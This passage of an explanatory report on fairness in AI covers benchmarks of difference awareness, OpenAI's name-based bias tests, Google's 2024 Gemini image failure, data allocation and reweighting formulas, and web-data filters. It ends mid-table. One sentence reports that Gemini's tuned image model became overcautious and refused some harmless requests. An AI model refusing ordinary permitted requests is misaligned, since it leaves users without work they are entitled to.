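Finally, a product can be unfair even when each model in it is fair on its own. Suppose an employer uses one model to score CVs and another to score recorded interviews, and hires people who pass both. Each model passes 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, so each selects men and women at the same rate. But if the same 50 men pass both tests and only ten women do, the employer hires 50 men and ten women. Many AI products combine models. For example, a chatbot may write the instructions for a separate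 image generator.

### The argument that a fair language model is impossible

Anthis and colleagues go beyond the conflict between criteria, arguing in five steps that a general-purpose language model cannot satisfy even one demanding criterion across all its uses.

1. The absence of a measured disparity is not fairness. Many tests check whether a model associates different words with men and women. A perfect score would at most establish a kind of demographic parity, which hardly anyone regards as sufficient.
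2. Developers cannot keep group membership out of the data. A lender can delete the column for gender, and Goldman Sachs defended its Apple Card in roughly these terms after married women reported much lower credit limits than their husbands. Text has no such column. If a story explains that Alice found a South American trip easy because she grew up in Portugal, deleting the country removes the reason. In Spanish and German, gender is part of the grammar.
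3. Fairness towards the people who supply content can lose its meaning. A search engine can give San Francisco's coffee shops equal exposure. But when someone asks how to roast coffee beans, a chatbot can draw its answer from several websites without sending a visitor to any of them. Their exposure is then equal at zero.
4. Different uses need different information. Gender shouldn't affect a loan, but it may be essential to medical advice or to an email about a conflict at work. Removing every attribute that is sensitive somewhere would leave a model of little use anywhere, and no current method reliably changes one association without disturbing others.
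5. Fairness in the parts does not guarantee fairness in the whole, as in the hiring example.

The second and fourth steps are strong objections to making a model fair by deleting information, but weaker objections to a model that has the information and does not use it for a particular answer. A loan officer usually knows an applicant's sex and can still decide without using it. So the main question is whether a single model can learn which standard applies in which situation.

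Anthis and colleagues suggest that models may eventually obey a general command to apply the right fairness standard in each context, though they warn that a model used to enforce fairness could reinforce its own blind spots. They also acknowledge that they did not develop their argument mathematically, that it might not apply to new definitions of fairness, and that nobody has established how far a model could partly satisfy the existing ones. Their argument rules out certifying a model as fair for every use. A developer can still test a model on CVs in one country and narrow any gap it finds, and Anthis and colleagues recommend that kind of work.

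### Equal treatment and real differences

Most fairness tests for language models reward treating groups identically. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 of them and found that a model that ignored group differences could score perfectly on 32. Yet the right answer sometimes depends on the group. The compulsory draft in the United States applies to men but not women. A shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab, but not for a baseball cap.

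Wang and colleagues wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Four sets are descriptive, with answers based on fact or law. They cover religion by country, over-representation in occupations, legal exceptions to discrimination rules, and grounds for asylum. The other four are normative, with answers that depend on values, and cover harmful assumptions, offensive statements, affirmative action, and cultural appropriation. In each set, half the questions require distinguishing between two groups and half require treating them the same.

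The first of their two measures, *difference awareness*, is the share of the 1,000 "different" questions on which the model picks the correct group. The second, *contextual awareness*, compares those correct answers with the cases where the model drew a distinction it shouldn't have:

Contextual awareness = correct distinctions ÷ (correct distinctions + distinctions on "same" questions)

Suppose a model picks the right group 600 times out of 1,000 and wrongly draws a distinction on 200 of the "same" questions. It scores 0.6 for difference awareness and 600 ÷ 800, or 0.75, for contextual awareness. Random guessing would score a third on both.

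Wang and colleagues tested ten models from five families in late 2024. Two, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, scored between 0.95 and 1 on established fairness tests but seldom exceeded 0.75 on the new measures. Models with better general knowledge scored higher on contextual awareness but not on difference awareness. The researchers suspect that difference awareness depends more on post-training. If so, developers can't simply wait for more capable models to improve it.

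The descriptive results are more convincing than the normative ones. One normative question is whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black or White Americans as management analysts, and the answer key says Black Americans. Many people would disagree, and so might a developer bound by political neutrality rules. A low score on such questions can reflect different values rather than an oversight. Wang and colleagues accept this and advise users to choose the question sets that match their own values instead of averaging all eight. Four of the sets also depend explicitly on American circumstances, and multiple-choice answers may not predict what a model writes in a letter or a story.

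### How a user's name changes the answers

In many conversations, equal treatment is the better default. People who ask for career advice rarely want the answer to depend on whether their name is Ashley or Brian. ChatGPT can store a user's name, and in 2024 it had access to the name in about 15% of chats. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study from OpenAI, tested what difference the name made. First-person fairness means fairness towards the person using the chatbot, as opposed to people whom a program ranks or screens.

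The researchers took the first message of real chats and generated new answers under names typical of different groups. A second model, GPT-4o, compared each pair of answers without knowing which name went with which answer. It judged whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would represent a harmful stereotype. In one example, a user asked for five "ECE" projects, which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering.

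A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so some pairs of responses will look stereotyped by chance. To correct for this, Eloundou and colleagues subtracted the rate of reverse stereotypes from the rate of stereotypes. Suppose women get the education answer 60% of the time and men 40%. A random pair matches the stereotype in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of cases and reverses it in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, for a net score of 20%. If the name made no difference, the two rates would be equal and the net score would be zero.

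The study covered six OpenAI models and 66 common tasks, from writing CVs to recommending restaurants. Over random English chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. The rate was highest for open-ended tasks, especially writing stories, where it exceeded 2% for the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The quality of the answers did not differ significantly by gender or race. Across tasks, stereotype rates were roughly twice as high when the user's name came from ChatGPT's memory feature as when it came from instructions the user had written.

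The most useful result for developers is that post-training greatly reduced how often a name brought out any stereotypes the models had learned from their data. Eloundou and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning, the stage that adjusts a model towards answers that score well. Across four models and several tasks, the final versions showed about 3 to 12 times less bias.

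The figures for race are less reliable. GPT-4o's ratings of gender stereotypes correlated strongly with those of human raters (0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the correlation was only 0.34 for comparisons between Hispanic and White names. OpenAI also acknowledged that the study dealt mainly with English, two genders and common American names. Because the test relies on names, it cannot detect a model that responds to how people write or what they ask about.

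OpenAI has since made the test harder and applied it to new models. Its safety report for GPT-5.5 includes a first-person fairness evaluation, and its 2026 report for GPT-5.6 describes the current method. The user gives a name in the first message and then asks for something, such as a fairy tale. OpenAI chose the more than 600 requests in the test because they had produced high rates of bias in an older model, GPT-4o mini. It considers them about ten times harder than ordinary traffic, so it divides the result by ten to estimate bias in normal use.

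This makes it possible to compare successive models, still with GPT-4o as the judge, but it probably makes the new ones look better than they are. Requests that exposed the weaknesses of a 2024 model may not expose those of a 2026 model, and dividing by ten assumes that the old ratio between hard and ordinary requests still holds.

### Google's image generator in February 2024

Google switched off the Gemini app's ability to create pictures of people about three weeks after introducing it, after its pictures of nineteenth-century senators and German soldiers had become notorious. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's account in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024).

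The feature ran on the image model Imagen 2. Google had tuned it to avoid earlier problems with image generators, including violent or sexual pictures and depictions of real people. Google also wanted the feature to suit users worldwide. Raghavan wrote that someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want to see people of only one ethnicity. But a request for "a Black teacher in a classroom" or for people in a particular historical setting should produce what the user asked for.

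According to Raghavan, the tuning for variety made no exception for requests where variety was plainly wrong. The model also became far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan does not say whether the tuning changed the model's weights, the wording of users' requests or both. Anthis and colleagues note that outsiders complained about the lack of such information.

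The historical failures are easy to understand as a missing distinction between requests that leave ethnicity open and requests that settle it. A request for "a football player" leaves it open, while "a Black teacher" states it. "A German soldier in 1943" largely settles it without naming any ethnicity, so a correction that looks only for explicit descriptions will treat that request like the one for a football player. In the terms of Wang and colleagues, Google had corrected the answers to the "same" questions but damaged the answers to the "different" ones.

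The model may have had the relevant knowledge, since a language model trained on a history of the Senate can state that no woman served there in the 1800s. The correction didn't use that fact. It changed how often certain people appeared, which a late adjustment can do quite well, but it could not distinguish stereotypes from historically accurate patterns.

An adjustment at deployment also can't supply what the training data lacks. An instruction can make an image generator draw more Ethiopian weddings, but if it learned from very few pictures of them, the clothes and food may still be wrong.

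### Instructions as a fairness measure

Developers have two common ways to correct a finished model through its prompts. They can add a standing instruction to the system prompt, such as a request to avoid stereotypes, or rewrite the user's request before the model receives it. In an image product, a language model might change "a pilot" to "a woman pilot in her fifties" in some requests and leave others unchanged. If unedited requests produce an image of a woman 5% of the time, specifying a woman in about 47% of all requests would raise the overall share to about half.

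These methods are inexpensive, need no retraining and take effect at once, and developers can reverse them in an afternoon. But someone has to choose the target share, and the rewriter has to detect every exception. Suppose a product makes a million pictures a day and 1% of requests are for historical groups whose makeup is fixed. A rewriter that detects 95% of those requests would still get 500 pictures wrong every day, and users would share the worst errors.

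Anthis and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Ganguli and colleagues improved text models' scores on bias and discrimination tests just by telling the models to avoid harmful answers. But most such tests reward identical treatment, so a prompt can raise a model's score by making it ignore group membership in every context.

Wang and colleagues tested that possibility by adding four published debiasing prompts to the questions they gave three of the larger models. One prompt includes a warning that it is illegal to take any protected characteristic into account. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case. The drop was much larger on the normative questions, but some factual answers changed as well. After an instruction to be fair, a model that had correctly answered that women were over-represented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was. The asylum questions were the exception,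 and Wang and colleagues suspect that the prompts made models more willing to grant one group a claim instead of denying it to both.

Prompts that instead encouraged models to notice differences raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness, because the models also drew distinctions where none belonged. General instructions seem to change how often a model draws distinctions without improving its judgement about when to draw them.

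Those experiments used models from 2024. Newer models may apply a general instruction more sensibly, and the link between general capability and contextual awareness gives some reason to hope so. For now, narrow instructions look safer than broad ones. A bank can tell a chatbot to ignore sex when it discusses loans, because the bank knows what the chatbot is for. The maker of a general-purpose assistant doesn't know how it will be used, so an instruction like "be unbiased" leaves the model to decide when to ignore a trait such as sex.

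Wang and colleagues suggest different remedies for different kinds of question. For questions of fact, a product can look up the law or employment figures in reliable documents and base its answer on them. For questions of value, a developer can specify when different treatment is appropriate, for instance only where a group is under-represented in an occupation. When a request is ambiguous, the product can let the user choose. For example, the Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" doesn't reveal whether the doctor is a man or a woman, so Google Translate offered both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor". This works when there are two short alternatives, but a user who asks for a 2,000-word story will not want to read two versions of it.

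## How group size in the data affects accuracy, and when reweighting helps

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that classified people in photographs as male or female, using official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. The error rate reached 34.7% for women with darker skin but never exceeded 0.8% for men with lighter skin. Two existing test collections were about 80% and 86% lighter-skinned, so an overall score on either could easily hide high error rates on people with darker skin. Microsoft, whose program was one of the three, responded by expanding its training data and starting new collections that focused on skin tone, gender and age. It reported that errors on people with darker skin fell by a factor of up to 20, but it had also improved the classifier itself, so the new data may not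 explain the whole improvement. Still, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) note in *Representation Matters* that the companies' targeted data collection often raised overall accuracy too.

### Why more data removes only part of the error

Whether more data would help another group depends on why its error is high. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's error into three parts:

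group error = noise + bias + variance

*Noise* is the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the information it receives. If two people have identical records and only one repays a loan, no program can get both right. The other two parts are easiest to understand by imagining that a developer trains the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh sample of the same size. *Bias*, in this statistical sense, is the gap between the models' typical answer and the best possible one. It arises when a model is too rigid, like a straight line drawn through a curve. *Variance* measures how much the individual models differ from their typical answer because of the luck of the draw. (For yes-or-no answers, the exact formula gives the parts weights, since a model that departs from a wrong typical answer corrects a mistake.)

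More examples of the same kind reduce variance but leave noise and bias unchanged. Suppose a model has an error of 7% for the majority and 15% for a minority. If the minority's 15 points consist of 5 from noise, 1 from bias and 9 from variance, extra data could close the gap. If they consist of 13 from noise, 1 from bias and 1 from variance, extra data can remove at most one point. To reduce the error further, the developer would have to collect new information about the people in that group, such as a medical test result that the records lack.

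Chen and colleagues also prove that when noise differs between groups, a model can equalise their errors only by using new information or by doing worse than it could for at least one group. In their view, most fairness methods do the latter. This is hard to defend in a hospital, where it means deliberately making worse predictions for some patients.

The researchers tried the approach on three tasks. The first was to predict from 32,561 American census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. The model missed 38.8% of high-earning men and 44.8% of high-earning women. This gap shrank by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, but when the researchers extrapolated the trend to unlimited data, a gap of about 4 percentage points remained. The gap in false positive rates, which were higher for men, would stay at about 8 points. More data of the same kind would therefore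 not equalise the results.

The researchers then checked which people accounted for the remaining gap. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. The rates were much closer in other occupations. One possible reason is that "manager" covers very different jobs and the available data explain men's pay better than women's. If so, more detailed job categories would help more than additional records.

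The second task was to predict deaths among 25,879 intensive-care patients from the notes in their files. Error was lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up only 3.4% of the data, while White patients made up 70.8%. The third task was to predict ratings from the text of book reviews. Error was higher for books by women, and the results suggested that more reviews of women's books might remove the whole gap. Additional data had looked insufficient to do this for the income predictions.

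Noise is very hard to measure, which weakens the method. Chen and colleagues estimated it with several techniques on the census data, and their results for men ranged from almost nothing to 29%. A developer can measure variance fairly directly by retraining on different samples, but will often have to guess how much of the remaining error is noise.

### A formula for group size

Rolf and colleagues turned this reasoning into a formula for datasets that mix several groups. For a group g, with n_g examples in a dataset of n examples, they propose:

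error of group g ≈ σ² · n_g^(−p) + τ² · n^(−q) + δ

The first term falls as the group's own data grows. The number σ² measures how much the model has to learn from that group in particular, and p sets how quickly it learns. Halving the term takes twice as much data from the group when p is 1, and four times as much when p is 0.5.

The middle term falls as the whole dataset grows, regardless of which group the examples come from. It represents how much each group benefits from other groups' data, and τ² and q play the same roles in it as σ² and p do in the first term. The last term, δ, is the error that would remain even with unlimited data, due to noise and any bias that more data cannot remove.

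Suppose a model predicts salaries in two regions where each extra year of experience adds the same amount to everyone's pay, but starting salaries differ. Records from both regions help the model estimate how much a year of experience adds, but only a region's own records help it estimate that region's starting salary. A region with few records will therefore have a larger error, even if the whole dataset is enormous.

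At one extreme, a developer trains a separate model for each group, so other groups' data can't help and τ² is zero. At the other, group membership is irrelevant to the task and the model treats it as such, so σ² is zero and the mix of groups makes no difference.

### The allocation that minimises average error

A developer with a fixed budget of n examples has to decide how many should come from each group. Moving examples between groups changes neither n nor the floor, so only the first term matters. Suppose the groups are alike, with the same σ² and p. Write γ_g for a group's share of the population and α_g for its share of the data. The part of the average error that the developer can influence is:

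σ² · n^(−p) · Σ γ_g · α_g^(−p)

Adding a little data from a group reduces this sum at a rate proportional to γ_g ÷ α_g^(p+1). At the best allocation, the rate must be equal for all groups. Otherwise the developer could lower the average by taking examples from a group with a low rate and giving them to a group with a high one. Setting the rates equal gives:

α_g proportional to γ_g^(1/(p+1))

If some groups are harder to learn than others, γ_g · σ_g² takes the place of γ_g, and the harder groups get more data.

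In this example, the population is 90% majority and 10% minority, p = 1, and σ²/n is 1 percentage point. The exponent is then one half, so the best shares are proportional to the square roots of 0.9 and 0.1, a ratio of three to one. The table shows the error above the floor, in percentage points.

| Training data | Majority | Minority | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional (90/10) | 1.1 | 10 | 2 |
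| Optimum (75/25) | 1.3 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Equal shares (50/50) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Here, shifting some of the data from the majority to the minority gives better average performance than proportional shares. The majority has so many examples that losing a sixth of them raises its error only slightly, while the minority's error falls by more than half. Equal shares give the same average as proportional shares and the best worst-group performance of the three options.

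For the earlier population of four groups, the same rule would give the smallest group about 230 of the 10,000 examples, compared with ten in a sample that matches the population's proportions.

Setting p = 1 simplifies the arithmetic but exaggerates the benefit. In Rolf and colleagues' main fits to real data, p was never above about 0.54 and was sometimes below 0.1. With p = 0.5, the minority's optimal share of the data drops from 25% to 19%. If σ²/√n is 1 percentage point, the average error is 1.26 points with proportional data, 1.23 at the optimum and 1.41 with equal shares. The optimum therefore barely improves on proportional data, and equal shares noticeably raise the average error, though they cut the minority's error from 3.2 to 1.4. Because the average person may gain almost nothing from giving small groups extra data, the reason for doing so often has to be concern for those groups.

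### Results on five datasets

Rolf and colleagues tested the formula on photographs of animals and vehicles, images of skin lesions from older and younger patients, reviews of history and fantasy books, records of online students with more and less education, and census incomes of women and men. They held the size of each training set fixed and varied one group's share from 0% to 100%.

Average error hardly changed over the middle range of group shares, though each group's own error could change considerably. Average error rose sharply only near the extremes, for instance when animals made up less than 10% of the pictures or older patients less than 20% of the lesion images. Within the middle range, developers can therefore choose the mix that best serves a group with high error, with little increase in average error.

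The relative importance of the terms varied by task. For the animal and vehicle pictures, nearly all the improvement came from a group's own examples. For the review, student and income data, the size of the whole dataset mattered more. But the fitted numbers were unstable, and Rolf and colleagues warn against reading much into their exact values.

They also tested whether a developer could use a small pilot study to decide what data to collect. They used 2,500 history and 2,500 fantasy reviews to estimate which mix would give the lowest error for the worse-served genre in a larger dataset. On average, the recommended mix did better on that measure than both proportional and equal shares, without raising overall error. But over ten pilots, the recommended share of history reviews for a new dataset of 40,000 reviews ranged from 0.002% to 82%.

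One result contradicts the formula's assumption that extra data never hurts. The full collection of lesion images includes a study that contains only benign lesions, many with coloured dots in the picture. Leaving this study out of the training data removed 7,401 of 16,965 images, yet the model's score for telling malignant from benign lesions in the other studies rose from 0.890 to 0.905, where 1 is perfect. A model can learn from such a source that a coloured dot means a lesion is benign, which doesn't help it classify images from other sources.

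### Reweighting existing data

Often a developer can't collect more data from a group and has to work with what exists. *Importance weighting* makes some examples count more than others during training. The developer looks for the model that minimises:

Σ_g (γ_g ÷ α_g) × (total loss on group g's examples)

Loss is the penalty for a wrong or uncertain answer, and γ_g is now the share that the developer wants the group to have. A group with half its proper share of the data gets double weight. *Group distributionally robust optimisation* sets no target shares and minimises the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

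max_g (total loss on group g's examples ÷ n_g)

As the model improves on one group, another may become the one it performs worst on, and training then focuses on that group. In practice, both methods usually add a penalty for overly complex models.

Reweighting a dataset does not add information about the minority group. Suppose a dataset is 90% majority and 10% minority, and the developer wants both groups to count equally. Each majority example gets a weight of 0.56 and each minority example a weight of 5, so a mislabelled minority example distorts the loss nine times as much as a mislabelled majority example. The weighted loss is correct on average, but if losses vary equally within both groups, its variance is 2.8 times what it would be in a dataset of the same size with equal shares. As a result, the model fits noise in a few heavily weighted examples.

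Rolf and colleagues prove a general version of this. The best weight for a group is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of losses within it. With any other weights, there is a different allocation of data among groups that would serve the same objective with less variance. If losses are equally spread in all groups, the best weights are equal, and the developer should adjust only through the choice of data.

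In the experiments, reweighting helped most when one group was almost absent from the training set, and the benefit shrank as the allocation improved. Robust optimisation beat importance weighting on both image tasks, and at some extreme allocations it also lowered average error. The researchers didn't try robust optimisation on the other three datasets. Importance weighting did little for the student and income data, and it made the book-review model worse. Neither method helped as much as starting with a good allocation.

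Concentrating on the worst group carries a further risk. If that group's error is high because of noise, robust optimisation will keep giving weight to mistakes that no model can avoid, making the model less accurate for everyone else. Before using it, a developer should check whether the group's error falls when the model trains on more data from that group.

### When a group's share makes no difference

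Sometimes a group's accuracy doesn't fall at all when its share of the training data shrinks. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned (trained further) models that they had already trained on a random sample. For this they used versions of a smaller dataset, all the same size, in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. The tasks were to sort coloured digits into odd and even, find fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, classify skin lesions, and detect toxic online comments.

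On the three real-world tasks, the slope of accuracy against a group's share of the data ranged from 0 to 0.14. A slope of 0.14 means that a group's accuracy rises by about 14 percentage points as its share goes from none of the data to all of it. The X-ray model performed equally well on older patients whether or not its fine-tuning data included any. The lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when it was trained without any of them.

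The usual explanations did not predict which groups would benefit. Alloula and colleagues found that the slope was not consistently related to whether a group had been rare in the original training data, had poor initial results, or had an unusual mix of right answers. For example, patients with medical support devices made up less than 20% of the original X-ray data, but extra images of them brought no improvement.

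Their own explanation is the *latent separation hypothesis*. Before a neural network gives its answer, it turns each input into a list of numbers, called a latent representation. If X-rays of older and younger patients with the same diagnosis produce similar lists, what the model learns from one group applies to the other. Otherwise, it needs examples from both. In Rolf and colleagues' formula, σ² is probably small for groups with similar representations.

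Separation is measured by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two groups' representations fall in any given region. A distance of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 means they don't overlap. In the odd-or-even model, digits above and below five were about twice as far apart as red and green digits. Removing one range of digits from the fine-tuning data sharply reduced accuracy on that range, whereas removing a colour had almost no effect.

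Alloula and colleagues also prove a theorem about two models that share the same fixed representation and differ only in their last layer, which each has learned from a different mix of groups. If the distance between the groups is at most ε among cases with the same right answer, then for each group:

change in the group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

With ε = 0.02 and a one-point change overall, no group's accuracy can change by more than five points. The bound holds if each correct answer is equally common in both groups, or if the accuracy measure gives each answer equal weight. Otherwise, a model that predicts "yes" more often could gain accuracy in a group with many positive cases and lose it in the other, even if the two groups' representations matched perfectly.

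The theorem guarantees that changing the mix has a limited effect when representations are similar, but it does not show that the mix is important when they differ. It also applies only to a fixed representation, whereas full training changes the representation as well. The guarantee is weak at the distances the researchers measured. For red and green digits, the distance was roughly 0.085, which permits a change of 17 points, more than the largest slope in the study.

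The better support for the hypothesis therefore comes from experiments. Separation correlated with sensitivity to the mix on all the real-world tasks, including when the researchers retrained whole models from scratch. In two large radiology models, balancing the data by sex or race had little effect, while balancing it by X-ray type or angle raised average group accuracy by two or three points. The researchers also trained a model to reduce the separation. Its sensitivity fell too, but only from a slope of 0.01 to 0.00, too small a change to show much about causes.

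These findings don't show that demographic groups can do without data of their own. Each experiment used a task with two possible answers and compared two broad groups at a time. A category such as "non-white" could contain a small community that the model serves badly. Alloula and colleagues warn that someone could misuse their work to avoid investing in data for marginalised groups.

*Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026), a study of intensive-care data, reports that the number of patients from a group in a new data source did not predict whether adding them would help that group. Like the lesion images with coloured dots, records from another source can differ from the existing data in ways that outweigh the benefit of having more examples.

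### Balancing groups and answers together

A dataset can contain equal numbers of men and women and still teach a model to prefer men, if most of the men in it were hired and most of the women were not. *Joint balancing* tries to break this link. It gives each combination of group and answer the weight:

(share of the group × share of the answer) ÷ share of the combination

Suppose half the past applicants were women and half of all applicants were hired, but hired women make up 10% of the records. If hiring were unrelated to sex, they would make up 25%, so each hired woman's record gets a weight of 0.25 ÷ 0.1, or 2.5. Once every group is weighted this way, sex no longer predicts who was hired.

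In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) investigated when balancing data works. They added a red or blue strip to pictures of digits, so that the colour usually indicated whether the digit was above or below five. A model trained on these pictures relied on the colour. On pictures without this link, its accuracy was 72% overall and 38% for the worst combination of colour and digit. After joint balancing, these figures rose to 88% and 84%.

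Two small changes to the pictures made the method fail. In one version, the position of a green cross was also linked to the answer. Balancing by colour did not remove this link, and worst-group accuracy was 56%. Similarly, a hiring dataset balanced by sex might still contain hobbies or schools that are linked to both sex and past decisions. In the other version, the strip's colour depended on the digit and the group together, so the model could not separate the two signals, and worst-group accuracy was 0%.

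A third test asked the model to predict from the text of Amazon reviews whether readers would find them helpful. Joint balancing made the model fairer, but it was 57% accurate on data like its own training set, compared with 66% for a model trained on data balanced only by answer. The direction of cause and effect matters here, because the text of a review influences readers' verdict on it, whereas a digit determines what its picture looks like.

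Schrouff and colleagues therefore recommend drawing a causal graph, a diagram of what influences what, before balancing any data. For the reviews and the mixed colour signal, their analysis favours penalising the model during training for relying on the unwanted clue. They also show that balancing the data first can interfere with this penalty. The advice is sensible for a hospital that understands how its records were produced, but nobody can draw a reliable causal graph for billions of web pages.

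### How far the results apply to general-purpose models

Nearly all of these experiments used classifiers, and most used no more than tens of thousands of examples. Each example had a group label. Pretraining data has few such labels, and neither reweighting method works without them. Language is the main exception, because software can identify most of the larger languages. Developers often give the smaller ones extra weight.

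The allocation formula also assumes that a developer can exchange one group's examples for another's. In pretraining, a small group's text may run out. The developer can then repeat that text, which amounts to importance weighting because the copies add no new information. Or the developer can discard some of the majority's text, but this shrinks the whole dataset and so raises the formula's middle term for every group.

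The distinction between shared and group-specific learning probably carries over to large language models. A model that has learned to summarise American reports may do quite well on Kenyan ones, but more American text will not teach it the name of a Kenyan village's festival. A group's own data probably matters most for local facts, vocabulary and customs, and least for general skills. This is an extrapolation, because Alloula and colleagues leave the mix of languages and subjects in large language models to future research.

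Post-training resembles the experiments more closely than pretraining does, because the budget is limited, the datasets are much smaller, and a developer who hires annotators can ask about their backgrounds. Developers can practically try several mixes and measure each group's results. For pretraining, a developer could train small models on different mixes and extrapolate, but a full run may be thousands of times larger than its pilot, and extrapolating from the book-review pilots produced wildly different recommendations for a dataset only eight times their size.

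## How web filters and dataset size decide who is included

Developers discard most of the web pages they collect before they decide how to mix the rest, so reweighting can't bring back a page that a filter has removed. C4, a collection that Google researchers built to train language models, began with the English pages in one snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) counted 1.4 trillion words in those pages and 156 billion, or 11%, in the finished collection.

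### How the filters work

A *word blocklist* is the simplest kind of filter. A program compares every word on a page with a list and discards the whole page if any word matches. C4's list contains "porn" and various slurs, but also "sex", so one use of that word removes a page about sex education or sex discrimination. The list's original purpose was to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions, where wrongly blocking a word does little harm.

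*Rules on length and form* remove text that doesn't look like ordinary prose. C4's rules drop lines that have fewer than three words or don't end in a punctuation mark, and pages with fewer than five sentences. The rules for Gopher, a DeepMind language model, also cover repetition, symbols, and whether a page contains enough very common English words, such as "the" and "with". Price lists and poems can easily fail these tests.

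A *quality classifier* learns from examples. For GPT-3, OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit as examples of good text, and compared them with a random sample of Common Crawl. The classifier gives each word or short phrase a positive weight if it is typical of the good examples and a negative one if it is typical of the rest. It then adds up the weights for a page and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

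P(high quality) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total weight))

A total of 2 gives a score of 0.88, and a total of −2 gives 0.12. OpenAI used the scores to set each page's chance of staying in the data, while some other developers discard every page below a cut-off. Either way, the score measures how closely a page resembles the chosen examples. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes a newer method in which developers write a definition of quality and ask a language model to rate pages against it.

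*Toxicity classifiers* work similarly, but they learn from comments that people have labelled as abusive or harmless. The developer chooses the score at which to remove a text. A lower threshold catches more abuse but also removes more harmless text.

For pictures, developers often use *image–text similarity*. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images with English captions, turns a picture into one list of numbers, u, and its caption into another, v. The filter then calculates the cosine of the angle between them:

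similarity = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

If the caption describes the picture well, the two lists should point in similar directions and give a high score. DataComp, a research project on image datasets, keeps pairs that score above 0.243, which is the top 30%. Most captions come from alt text, the descriptions that website owners write for blind visitors and search engines. A good photograph with an accurate Thai caption may get a low score because CLIP learned from English.

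### Whose pages the filters removed

Dodge and colleagues took 100,000 pages that C4's blocklist had removed and grouped them by topic. Only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual, and other groups dealt with medicine, law or politics. The blocklist removed about 8% of the pages that had passed C4's other filters, but 21% of the words. The removed pages were on average more than three times as long as the pages that were kept, probably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

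Of the identity terms the researchers checked, words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian" and "gay", were the most strongly linked to removal. In a small sample they read, 22% of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither sexual nor offensive. Most of the sample was material the blocklist was meant to catch, but the list also removed discussions of same-sex marriage. It removed 42% of pages in African American English, compared with 6% of those in White-aligned English.

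The GPT-3 filter has subtler effects. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt it and scored 910,000 articles from American high-school newspapers. Schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, but each effect was modest. For example, a school's average score was one point higher for every 17-percentage-point increase in the share of local adults with degrees. Together, the school and neighbourhood characteristics explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

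The students' choice of topic mattered more. Among opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher on average than one about food. The filter also gave reliable and unreliable news outlets similar scores, so it wasn't much use for selecting accurate text.

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) drew information about website authors from "about" pages, where people and organisations describe themselves. The study collected 10.3 million websites with such a page and ran ten filters on another page from each site. One program for detecting English was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as a page from Northern Europe. Some of the Asian pages included paragraphs in another language, but in other cases the detectors failed to recognise English that contained local names, so a page written in English could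 still be excluded from an English dataset.

The quality classifiers mostly sorted pages by subject. Using the GPT-3-style classifier to remove the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages would remove a third of those by home inspectors, but a much smaller share of those by journalists and game developers. Nearly all the filters removed organisations' pages more often than individuals' pages, even on the same topic, and a country's wealth had no significant relationship with its scores. These two results contradict the idea that filters always favour the powerful.

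The DataComp filter widened an existing gap between the numbers of pictures of men and women. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, used commercial software to guess the sex of people in about 11,000 pictures that each showed one face. Pictures of men outnumbered pictures of women by 42.1% before filtering and 63.9% afterwards. A different method of guessing gave a smaller surplus, which rose from about 26% to 39%. The filter also kept 48% of picture-caption pairs with English captions, compared with 30% of all pairs, and tended to remove captions with words such as "lesbian" and "transgender".

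These figures don't prove that CLIP responds to a person's sex, because pictures of men may come more often from websites with careful captions. But the effect on the training set is the same whatever the cause.

### The 2026 audit of filters and guardrails

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (June 2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues compared four filters with three guardrails, which are models that check requests or answers for harmful content after a product's release. They searched 102,727 English documents from Common Crawl for sentences that mentioned a person's gender or region of origin, using terms such as nationalities and looking up named people in Wikidata, a public database.

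Two of the filters were word lists, Hatebase, which contains slurs, and the Shutterstock list of sexual vocabulary that C4 used. The other two were classifiers. Dolma's was trained on labelled online comments, and HateBERT on text from Reddit communities banned for abuse. The guardrails were Llama Guard 3 from Meta, Qwen3Guard from Alibaba, and MD-Judge, a research model.

The table shows how often each system flagged sentences that mentioned different groups. All the sentences compared had already triggered at least one of the four filters.

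| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatebase | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
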